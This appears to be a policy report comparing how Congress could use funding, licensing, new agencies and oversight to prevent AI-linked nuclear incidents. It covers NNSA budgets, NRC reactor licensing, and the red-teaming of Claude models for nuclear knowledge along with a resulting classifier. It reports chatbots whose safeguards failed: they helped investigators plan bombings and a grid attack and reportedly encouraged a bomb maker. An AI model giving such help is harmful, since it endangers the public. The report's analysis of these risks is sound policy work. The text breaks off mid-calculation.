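# Legislative Options for Preventing AI-Linked Nuclear Incidents: Funding, Licensing, New Agencies and Oversight Compared

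## What counts as an AI-linked nuclear incident, and who is responsible for preventing one?

An AI-linked nuclear incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or worsens an accident, an attack or a mistaken decision involving nuclear weapons, nuclear plants or nuclear materials. The phrase has no fixed legal meaning. It covers three areas that US law treats separately: military systems that detect missile attacks, nuclear power plants, and federal efforts to keep bomb-making knowledge from people who might misuse it.

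The US Congress has four main ways to make an AI-linked nuclear incident less likely. It can pay for safety work, require permission or proof of safety before an activity begins, create a new agency or office, or order continuing supervision. Congress has used all four on nuclear technology since the 1940s. Federal rules for AI are much newer and still rest largely on presidential orders and voluntary agreements with AI companies.

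### Three dangers

The gravest danger is that an AI tool misleads the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that US early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, while human operators interpret the results. An AI program that took over some of that interpretation could mistake a sensor fault for incoming missiles. A similar error occurred without AI in 1983, when a Soviet warning system signalled an American attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A *Foreign Affairs* analysis, summarised in Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, warns that AI could "hallucinate" an attack (produce a plausible but false output) and put American officials in Petrov's position. They would have minutes to decide,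 and US law does not require the president to consult anyone.

AI could also reduce false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. A law that kept all AI out of warning systems would give up these gains. But Agahi says that detecting a launch is different from judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

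The danger extends beyond early-warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points to AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, all of which shape what leaders believe in a crisis. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* adds systems that try to predict a nuclear launch. An error in one of these systems could prompt a pre-emptive strike when no missile has been launched.

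The concern at a civil nuclear plant is that an AI system could contribute to an accident or a security breach. A maintenance program trained on years of normal operation might rate a failing cooling pump as healthy, or a network monitoring program might classify an intruder's traffic as routine. Errors could also start at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors and nuclear materials. The NRC has research projects on using machine learning to plan inspections, and a poor model could steer inspectors away from the equipment that most needs checking.

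The remaining danger is that an AI model helps someone build a weapon. A chatbot might help an attacker plan a radiological device, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. A nuclear weapon is much harder to build because it needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so a radiological device is probably the more immediate danger.

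### Has one already happened?

Press reports up to early December 2026 describe no false attack warning, reactor accident or nuclear device that an official body has publicly blamed on AI. In the closest case, a report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Two of CNN's four sources said that armed troops were preparing to board, according to nuclear-news' reprint of the article (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

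Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the model was under direct human supervision. A rule that merely keeps a human in the process would not have caught the mistake.

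This account relies on anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal departments) to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. The episode also only marginally fits the subject, because it involved no nuclear weapon, warning system or plant. It is best described as a near miss, in which a false claim about nuclear material, made with AI, almost led to an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers.

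There is no comparable case from civil plants. In late summer 2026, a fuel assembly tipped as it went into the Palisades reactor in Michigan, which its owner, Holtec, is restarting. The National's *Shadow cast over US nuclear revival after Palisades reactor incident* (2026) mentions AI only as a source of demand for electricity. The NRC was investigating, but Holtec's own staff had concluded that the event did not trigger the agency's safety reporting requirements. If operators are the first to decide whether an event must be reported, a faulty AI tool could contribute to a minor event without ever appearing in a public record.

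As for weapons, the known cases involve ordinary explosives:

- The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, police said. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a device, as MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* recounts.
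- In November 2026 a court heard that AI had encouraged a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device, according to Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026).
- The same month, Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

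These cases are good evidence that chatbots' safeguards can fail, but we can infer little from them about nuclear weapons, which require rarer knowledge and much rarer materials. On the military side, the lack of a confirmed incident is weak evidence that none has occurred, since secrecy could hide a false alarm for years.

### Who is responsible

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs the warning and command systems, so it is responsible for the AI in them. Its current instructions come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. The memorandum directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The public text does not use the word "nuclear", though a classified annex may address the subject. Separate policies reserve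 the launch decision for humans.

Responsibility for this danger is more scattered than an organisation chart suggests. Sandia, one of the national laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command settings, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, and it maintains the country's warheads and works against proliferation and nuclear terrorism. So one department may build a tool that another relies on in a crisis. Intelligence comes from many more offices. Ynetnews reports that US officials told CNN no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before commanders act on it, and this gap let the ship report through.

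Responsibility is clearest for civil plants, which the NRC licenses and inspects. In October 2024, the NRC judged its existing rules generally sufficient for AI. (The NRC page explaining this now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for all AI since September 2026.) But the NRC deals mainly with the company that runs the plant, and the firm that wrote the AI software usually holds no NRC licence.

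Of the incident types, AI-assisted weapon-building has the most government bodies working to prevent it, but they have the least authority. NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) chairs a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, including nuclear risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. CAISI also holds the voluntary agreements under which developers submit models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists the agreements' focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not mention nuclear risk.

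An executive order of June 2026 added another channel, a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments design the framework in consultation with Commerce. The Energy Department has the nuclear expertise but is not on that list, which makes sense for an order about cybersecurity. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) believes similar arrangements for nuclear and other weapons risks could follow, but this order does not create them.

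| Danger | Main body responsible | Others with a share | Where responsibility is split or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misleads people who decide on nuclear use | Defense Department | NNSA laboratories; intelligence agencies | No common rule for checking AI-generated intelligence |
| AI contributes to an accident or breach at a civil plant | NRC | Plant operators | AI suppliers usually hold no NRC licence |
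| AI helps someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon | NNSA, for testing | Commerce Department (CAISI) | Testing before release depends on developers' consent |

### The four tools

Funding involves two kinds of law. An authorisation creates or continues a programme and sets its rules, but does not itself provide money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, is an authorisation. It could order the Defense Department to study how AI misreads warning data, but the study could not start until the department had an appropriation to pay for it. Presidents face the same limit. The June memorandum, for example, makes its plan for an AI test range "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress can also provide money directly in other laws, as when the One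 Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI work with its laboratories and industry.

A licence is a regulator's permission for an outside party to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The regulator can attach conditions to the licence and can revoke it. Certification is a formal finding that a design or system meets a stated standard, and it may not include permission to do anything. For example, the NRC can certify a reactor design, but a company still needs a licence to build the reactor. Congress can combine the two by forbidding the use of a system until a named official certifies it. This option matters most for the military, because the government does not ordinarily license its own weapons.

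Congress can also create an agency or office and give it a mission, staff and legal powers. It created NNSA this way in a 1999 defence authorisation law. A body that exists only by an official's decision is easier to change or close. CAISI was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary re-established it under its present name. A later secretary could rename it again or close it, unless Congress writes it into law.

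Oversight means supervising an activity after it has begun, through inspections, audits, incident reports and orders to correct or stop. A regulator bases a licensing decision on what it knows at the time, but oversight can catch later changes, and AI software may change often. Congressional hearings and letters, such as the one from Warner, Reed and Coons, are also called oversight. They can expose a problem, but Congress cannot shut down a system by letter.

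### How to compare them

Funding and licensing cover different parties. Appropriations affect agencies and the recipients of their money. Licensing applies to private companies, and could in principle bind an AI developer that takes no government money. Neither does much about a foreign developer that never enters the US market, or about a model that is already free to download.

Speed varies just as widely. The June memorandum gave agencies 90 or 120 days for most of its tasks, while the NRC took 16 months just to assess whether its existing rules suited AI. A new agency must hire people and write rules before it can enforce anything. Companies bear compliance costs on top of federal spending, and slow approval can delay a tool that would have prevented a false alarm.

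Who can undo a measure also matters. President Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in October 2024, and President Trump rescinded it about 20 months later with one sentence of his own memorandum. The testing taskforce that CAISI chairs had begun as a way to carry out the Biden memorandum. The three senators criticised the revocation, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June directives as a turn towards caution. Trump could rescind the memorandum without a vote in Congress, whereas a statute lasts until Congress passes another one. An agency can still neglect a statute or run out of money to enforce it.

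Finally, the body holding the tool may lack expertise or independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. Independence may be harder to secure. The Defense Department would be judging systems that it is under orders to adopt quickly. NNSA tests AI models for nuclear risk while looking for ways to use AI to speed up its own weapons work. According to The National, the NRC has become vocal under Trump's influence about the need for more nuclear projects. A licence or certificate from such a body may still be sound, but outsiders will find it hard to tell, and a weak approval can do more harm than none if operators stop checking for themselves.

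## What can Congress achieve with funding alone?

Funding is often the easiest tool for Congress to use, because it needs no new regulator and no new powers over private companies. An agency that already has the experts and the authority may lack only the money. Congress can also stop a federal programme by cutting off its money, which works about as surely as a direct ban. But funding has much less effect on a company that does not want federal money, and private companies build the most capable AI models.

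### From a budget line to an instruction

Each year the NDAA authorises NNSA's funding and the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act provides it. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) shows that the two amounts can differ widely. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $2.39 billion for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, the NNSA account that covers nonproliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. The armed services committees of both chambers backed the full amount. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.08 billion, 13% less, and the Senate Appropriations Committee had not produced a bill by mid-July.

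In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* request, the proposed legal text covers the whole account in one sentence, with one broad total and no mention of AI. The breakdown by programme appears in later tables, outside that text. So if Congress wants a particular safety job done, it has to add specific instructions.

Congress can write a dedicated sum into law even if the administration did not ask for one. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested no discretionary money for a nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile. Congress authorised $210 million anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. It could do the same for AI testing if the appropriators agreed.

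A weaker method is report language, the instructions a committee puts in the report accompanying its bill. These instructions are not law, but agencies have good reason to follow them because the same committee will consider their next budget. An agency can more easily ignore a report that "encourages" it to act than one that "directs" it to. In 2026, House appropriators "encouraged" NNSA to share its laboratories' knowledge of tamper-resistant systems with makers of commercial AI hardware. The Senate Armed Services Committee "directed" NNSA to brief Congress on its use of AI in weapons design. The Congressional Research Service lists dozens of such requests from the 2026 reports, but none concerns testing AI models for nuclear risk, though adding one would cost almost nothing.

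If an agency is slow to comply, Congress can withhold funds its leaders want. The Senate committee's defence bill would restrict the NNSA Administrator's travel funds until he submits a report on domestic uranium enrichment that an earlier law required. The sum is small, but the restriction affects the official who can end the delay. Congress could use the same kind of restriction to obtain a report on AI tests.

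### Bans on spending

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money for a stated purpose. In the clearest nuclear example, every year from fiscal 2017, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to bar the Air Force from spending money to reduce the number of deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based part of the US nuclear force, below 400.

Congress used to have to renew the ban each year. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18, 2025, moved it into Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent law on the armed forces, where it remains in force until Congress passes another law to change it. The act also required the Air Force to keep at least 450 launch facilities, 50 more than the minimum number of missiles. The Federation of American Scientists, which calls the 400-missile minimum arbitrary, believes Congress wanted to protect the ICBM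 force while its replacement, the Sentinel missile, ran late and over budget.

A limit on AI in the nuclear arsenal could also start as a yearly funding condition and become permanent once enough members of Congress are used to it. A bill to bar funds for autonomous nuclear launch would use this kind of condition. Funding conditions suit the military danger well because the government owns and pays for all the systems involved.

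Auditors can easily count missiles, but they would find it much harder to establish whether a program that ranks possible launches for a human operator has begun, in practice, to make the decision. A spending ban needs a boundary that auditors can find in contracts and accounts. That boundary is fairly clear for a system that could launch a weapon by itself, but much less clear for software that summarises intelligence. Permanence is also a drawback, because if Congress banned a type of software from warning systems and that software later proved good at spotting false alarms, the ban would stay in force until Congress had the votes to repeal it.

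### Testing AI models for nuclear knowledge

To address the risk that AI helps someone build a nuclear weapon, Congress can fund expertise that AI companies mostly lack. Judging whether a chatbot's answer about weapon design is correct can require classified knowledge. NNSA employs people who have that knowledge and are legally allowed to use it.

In April 2024 the agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes the work as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail. In this case, they tried to get the model to give dangerous nuclear help. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. The company did not disclose what the testers found.

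The tests did lead to a practical tool. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations the way a spam filter sorts email, which it had built with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The work was awkward because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA listed signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on harmful and harmless artificial prompts. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

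The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These are good results, but the test was small and its mix of prompts was unlike real use. All the errors were missed harmful prompts. They made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless prompts. None of the harmless prompts was misclassified, but a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate after *n* tries without an error at about 3/*n*, which is just under 4% for these prompts.

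Even a lower false-positive rate would matter, because almost everyone who discusses nuclear subjects with a chatbot has an innocent reason. Suppose 10,000 nuclear conversations include ten dangerous ones, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones. A person or another program would then have to separate the dangerous conversations from the harmless ones.

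When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, the classifier mistakenly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but the company's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

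Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the exercise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to block. Her objection is strong against the idea of a chatbot leaking a warhead design, but weaker for radiological devices, which depend less on secrets, and for a model that gathers and explains scattered public information. NNSA's findings might settle the dispute, but they are not public. Members of Congress could ask for a classified briefing before deciding how much more testing to fund.

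Testing also needs computers. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to upgrade federal agencies' technology, approved $28.4 million for an NNSA project that began in December 2025. According to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, NNSA's limited AI infrastructure prevents it from evaluating models rapidly. Only part of the money addresses this, because the project also automates the mapping of wildfires, which can threaten nuclear sites, and moves a radiation assessment tool from desktop computers to the cloud. The remaining work is to build, deploy and test AI models for nuclear security. The fund gives no breakdown, so the amount for testing outside companies' models could be a small fraction of the total. By spring 2026, NNSA had committed $7.8 million for the whole project.

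### The order to test no longer applies

NNSA began its tests before any president had ordered them in detail. The White House memorandum of October 2024 then set deadlines. The Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, had 120 days to seek a capability for rapid, systematic testing of nuclear and radiological risk. Within 30 days of receiving a frontier model, it was to finish an initial evaluation. Testers were to examine the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after changes that might make it more capable. At least once a year, the department had to send the president a summary of its findings and recommend whether any problems needed correcting.

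None of this still applies, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the earlier one "and associated guidance". The new memorandum's public text contains no order to test models for nuclear risk. It mentions joint red-teaming only as something that partnerships with "willing" companies may include, and those partnerships are meant to protect American AI from threats such as theft. The classified annex, due by early September, may go further.

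The testing can continue without the order. In its fiscal 2027 request, the Department of Energy asks for money to keep experts who can evaluate the "knowledge, capabilities, and implications of frontier AI models", wording that closely matches the 2024 memorandum. The request dates from April 2026, two months before the rescission, but it describes the work as part of NNSA's existing mission against nuclear terrorism. The rescission removed the 30-day deadline and the yearly report. Congress could restore both in a paragraph of the appropriations act, but it would have to renew the paragraph each year unless it made the requirement permanent.

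### Money for testing AI and money for using it

The experts who evaluate AI models work in an NNSA programme named Nuclear Threat Science. The Department of Energy calls the programme NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction, and wants to raise its budget from $148.0 million to $200.1 million. The increase isn't all AI money, because the programme also studies improvised nuclear devices and stolen foreign weapons, runs experiments on nuclear materials, and assesses the risks of new reactors. The budget tables show no separate sum for testing AI models.

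Money for adopting AI is easier to find. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gave NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* request. NNSA is also contributing to the Genesis Mission, the department's project to use AI for scientific discovery. Partly to support that work, NNSA has authorised its first cloud system for secret nuclear data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The article quotes Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, as saying that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and must keep up with industry.

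In the War on the Rocks article *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA's administrator describes how the agency's scientists used generative AI and 3D printing to produce Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. He presents it as a model for developing future systems faster and more cheaply. He distinguishes this work from decisions to use nuclear weapons, which are for the president alone.

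Some of the spending on AI adoption may also help safety, since testers need secure computers and people who understand AI too. But outsiders can trace the money for adoption more easily than the money for testing. A separate budget line for AI risk would let Congress see how much NNSA spends on it and whether that amount shrinks when other work becomes urgent.

The wider budget moves money away from securing nuclear material and towards responding to threats. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview* proposes a 10% cut to the nonproliferation programmes and a 29% increase for counterterrorism and incident response. The main changes are these:

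| NNSA programme | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Material Security (protects nuclear and radioactive material, and stops smuggling) | $525.3 million | $390.6 million | −26% |
| Material Management and Minimization (removes or reduces weapons-usable material) | $328.0 million | $265.8 million | −19% |
| Nonproliferation research and development | $808.8 million | $819.0 million | +1% |
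| Nuclear Threat Science (includes AI model evaluations) | $148.0 million | $200.1 million | +35% |
| Nuclear Emergency Support Team (responds to nuclear and radiological threats) | $268.0 million | $321.4 million | +20% |
| Nuclear forensics (traces the origin of material or a device) | $62.9 million | $83.3 million | +32% |

### Paying to remove the material

The cuts matter for AI because someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot still needs nuclear or radioactive material. Programmes that lock up or destroy that material help protect against AI-assisted weapons whichever model the attacker used, and they don't need any AI company's consent. The best precedent is the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union.

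The results are also fairly easy to check. An inspector can confirm that a research reactor has stopped using highly enriched uranium, whereas nobody can directly observe an attack that a chatbot's safeguards prevented. In fiscal 2027 the Department of Energy plans to convert more reactors from highly enriched uranium or verify that they have shut down. It will also send equipment to Norway to dilute that country's remaining highly enriched uranium until it can't be used in a weapon.

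Similar work at home aims to make radiological devices harder to build. Some hospitals treat blood with machines that contain caesium chloride, a radioactive source that an attacker might steal. Congress has told NNSA to eliminate these machines in the United States by the end of 2027. Both committees' defence bills for fiscal 2027 would let the agency pay the full cost of replacing them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hospitals would then have little financial reason to keep their old machines.

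The department has reasons for the proposed cuts: Global Material Security is still using extra money that Congress added in fiscal 2026, and some of the work under Material Management and Minimization is moving to the weapons account. But the request for Global Material Security is about a fifth below its fiscal 2025 budget, and the department projects that funding will stay below that level through fiscal 2031, which is too long for leftover money to explain. House appropriators want to cut further, partly to reduce other countries' long-term dependence on American help. That may be a fair aim for countries that can pay for their own guards. But if AI is making weapons knowledge easier to obtain, weakening the protection of nuclear material would be a mistake.

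### Access that money cannot buy

NNSA can test a company's private model only if the company hands it over. The 30-day limit in the 2024 memorandum started when NNSA received a model, so it never took effect if a developer refused to provide one. Other companies can also decide whether to use the classifier approach that Anthropic offered to share through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

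Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so NNSA can test one without permission if it has the funding. If NNSA finds that the model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, though, funding alone can't remove the danger, because the developer can't recall the copies that people already have.

Federal contracts offer some leverage over companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Congress could forbid agencies to buy AI from any developer that refuses to let its models be tested for nuclear risks. The White House memorandum of June 2026 already directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

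This leverage is limited, because a company may prefer to lose the contract. Using it can also damage the cooperation that testing needs. On February 27, 2026, after a public clash with Anthropic over AI safeguards, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Salem pointed to possible consequences for NNSA, which had built its classifier with Anthropic. The dispute put this nuclear testing partnership at risk even though it was about other issues. Compulsory testing would be more secure, but Congress cannot create it through an appropriation to NNSA alone.

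### When the money arrives late

The proposed text for NNSA's nonproliferation account lets the agency keep the money "until expended", so a test that runs past the end of September need not stop. This avoids the one-year limit for which federal safety programmes are often criticised. But a large unspent balance can give Congress a reason to cut funding. House appropriators cited $2.61 billion that NNSA had not yet committed in its weapons account when they explained why they would give that account 20% less than NNSA requested.

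The more serious problem is that NNSA cannot know how much it will receive next year. If Congress fails to pass its regular spending bills, it can pass a continuing resolution, which generally keeps spending near the previous level. NNSA operated under a full-year resolution in fiscal 2025. Nuclear Threat Science received $147.979 million that year and the same amount in fiscal 2026, while the AI models it had to assess became much more capable. Under another continuing resolution at that level, the program would not get the $52.1 million increase the department now wants.

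If Congress passes neither kind of bill, an agency may have to send staff home, as NNSA did in 2025. Furloughs are a particular risk for AI testing because few people understand both nuclear weapons and frontier models, and AI companies can hire some of them away. The House bill would also hold NNSA's budget for federal salaries and expenses at $525 million, $52.1 million below the request.

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team shows how long a gap can last. Its budget fell about 5% in fiscal 2026, and it deferred some training that year. The Department of Energy does not expect to restore full readiness until the middle of fiscal 2027, even with the increase it has requested.

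Congress can commit funding for several years at a time. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave NNSA $3.89 billion on top of its regular budget, available through fiscal 2029. All of it went to the weapons account. A much smaller multi-year sum for AI evaluations would let NNSA hire specialists whose jobs don't depend on the next spending bill.

### Should AI developers pay for the tests?

The companies that the NRC regulates pay most of its costs through fees. Congress could similarly charge AI developers for nuclear evaluations of their models. The companies that profit from a new model would pay to test whether it is dangerous, and the testing budget could grow with the number of models. AI testing would also compete less with warheads for money. Weapons account for 84% of NNSA's fiscal 2027 request, while nonproliferation and counterterrorism together account for only about 7%.

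Fees could compromise a testing office's independence. An office that relies on fees from a handful of large developers may hesitate to give one of them bad news, particularly if a delayed release would reduce the office's income. Fees also do not guarantee a stable workforce, since the NRC collects them and has still lost staff. They could burden small developers far more than large ones, unless Congress tied the charge to revenue or to the computing power used in training.

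The biggest obstacle to charging AI developers for testing is that they need no licence to release a model, whereas nuclear operators pay the NRC because they need one. A company that volunteers for testing could avoid the fee by withdrawing. Congress would have to make the tests compulsory before it could rely on fees, and until then an appropriation is the safer way to pay for them.

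## How does the United States license nuclear reactors, and at what cost?

To build or run a commercial power reactor in the United States, a company has to convince the NRC that the plant will be safe enough. That process has often been slow and expensive, and the government has been rewriting much of it since May 2025.

### From application to licence

The oldest route, in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, requires a construction permit and, later, an operating licence. To get the permit, a company submits an environmental report, evidence that it can pay for the project, and a preliminary safety analysis report. The safety report describes the site, the design and possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. For each accident, the company has to explain how the plant would cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material.

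NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. Engineers then examine the company's analysis, run some of their own calculations and send the company questions, which can take months to answer if they require new tests. The staff publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation. They also assess the project's environmental effects.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gives the NRC's commissioners a second opinion. Congress created the committee in 1957 and allows it up to 15 members, though it has recently had nine. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule narrowing the committee's work. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals. It would also lose its right to recommend a new regulation and receive a reply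 within 90 days. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change will focus the committee on "novel and safety-significant issues", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). An AI system that controlled a reactor would probably qualify. But if the committee saw the same problem in several applications, it would have less power to press for a general rule on AI.

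People with a stake in the decision, such as those who live near the site, can request a hearing and raise specific objections. Until December 2026, the NRC had to hold a hearing on a new reactor even if nobody objected. On December 3, President Trump signed a law ending that requirement, along with the wider changes described in AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The provision ending it came from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act* (2025). As introduced, that bill let the NRC issue a permit or licence after 30 days' public notice if nobody requested a hearing.

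Contested hearings are also getting shorter. They often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). For hearings announced on or after December 3, 2026, the NRC expects to finish complex cases in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A hearing will start soon after the presiding judges accept an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. This saves time, but opponents may have to argue about a design before they can read the staff's conclusions on it.

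If the NRC grants the permit, the company can build. It must then submit a final safety analysis report and get an operating licence before it can run the plant. The licence lasts up to 40 years and has detailed conditions, such as limits on temperatures and pressures, regular equipment tests, and a limit on how long the plant may keep running with a backup pump out of order. NRC inspectors check that the operator follows these conditions, and separate rules govern later changes to the plant. The NRC can fine an operator that breaks the rules, or suspend or revoke its licence.

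### What the applicant has to prove

To license a reactor, the NRC has to find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of the public health and safety", which does not mean the reactor must be free of risk. House members restated this standard in a reactor bill printed in the Congressional Record (2024). The Atomic Energy Act doesn't define "adequate", so the NRC gives the word its meaning through its regulations, and generally treats a plant that meets them as safe enough. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it may do so when it weighs safety measures that go further.

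The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the NRC can refuse a licence if the company fails to show that its design is safe, without having to show that the design is dangerous. An opponent at a hearing must support an objection with facts or expert opinion, but the company still has to prove its case on that point. Under this rule, a company that wanted an AI program to control a cooling system would have to show that the program was reliable, even if its own engineers could not fully explain the program's outputs.

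To hold a licence, the operator of a large reactor must also carry $500 million of private insurance under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large US reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to more than $15 billion. Owners therefore have a financial interest in the safety of each other's plants. Congress would decide how to cover any damage above that total.

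The insurance covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, including suppliers, so people harmed can claim without working out which company's part failed. But a software firm whose AI contributed to the accident would probably not have to pay for damage outside the plant, so the threat of lawsuits gives it less reason to be careful. The NRC has to catch poor software by questioning the plant's operator.

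### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant would suffer a serious accident. They start with an event that could lead to one, estimate how often that event happens, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safety system fails to respond.

Take an imaginary plant that loses power from the electrical grid once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two backup diesel generators, and each has a 2% chance of failing when needed. It also has a steam-driven pump with a 5% chance of failing. Any one of the three can keep the fuel cool, so the core suffers damage only if all of them fail:

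0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000001 per year

This is one accident in a million years. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 years for each reactor, so the imaginary plant's rate is 100 times lower. The benchmark is a goal, not a legal limit, and it covers every way the core could be damaged. A real assessment therefore repeats the calculation for many sequences of failures and adds up the results.

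The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose that whenever the plant loses grid power, there is also a 1 in 200 chance that a single cause disables all three backups. The frequency of core damage from that cause alone is:

0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 per year

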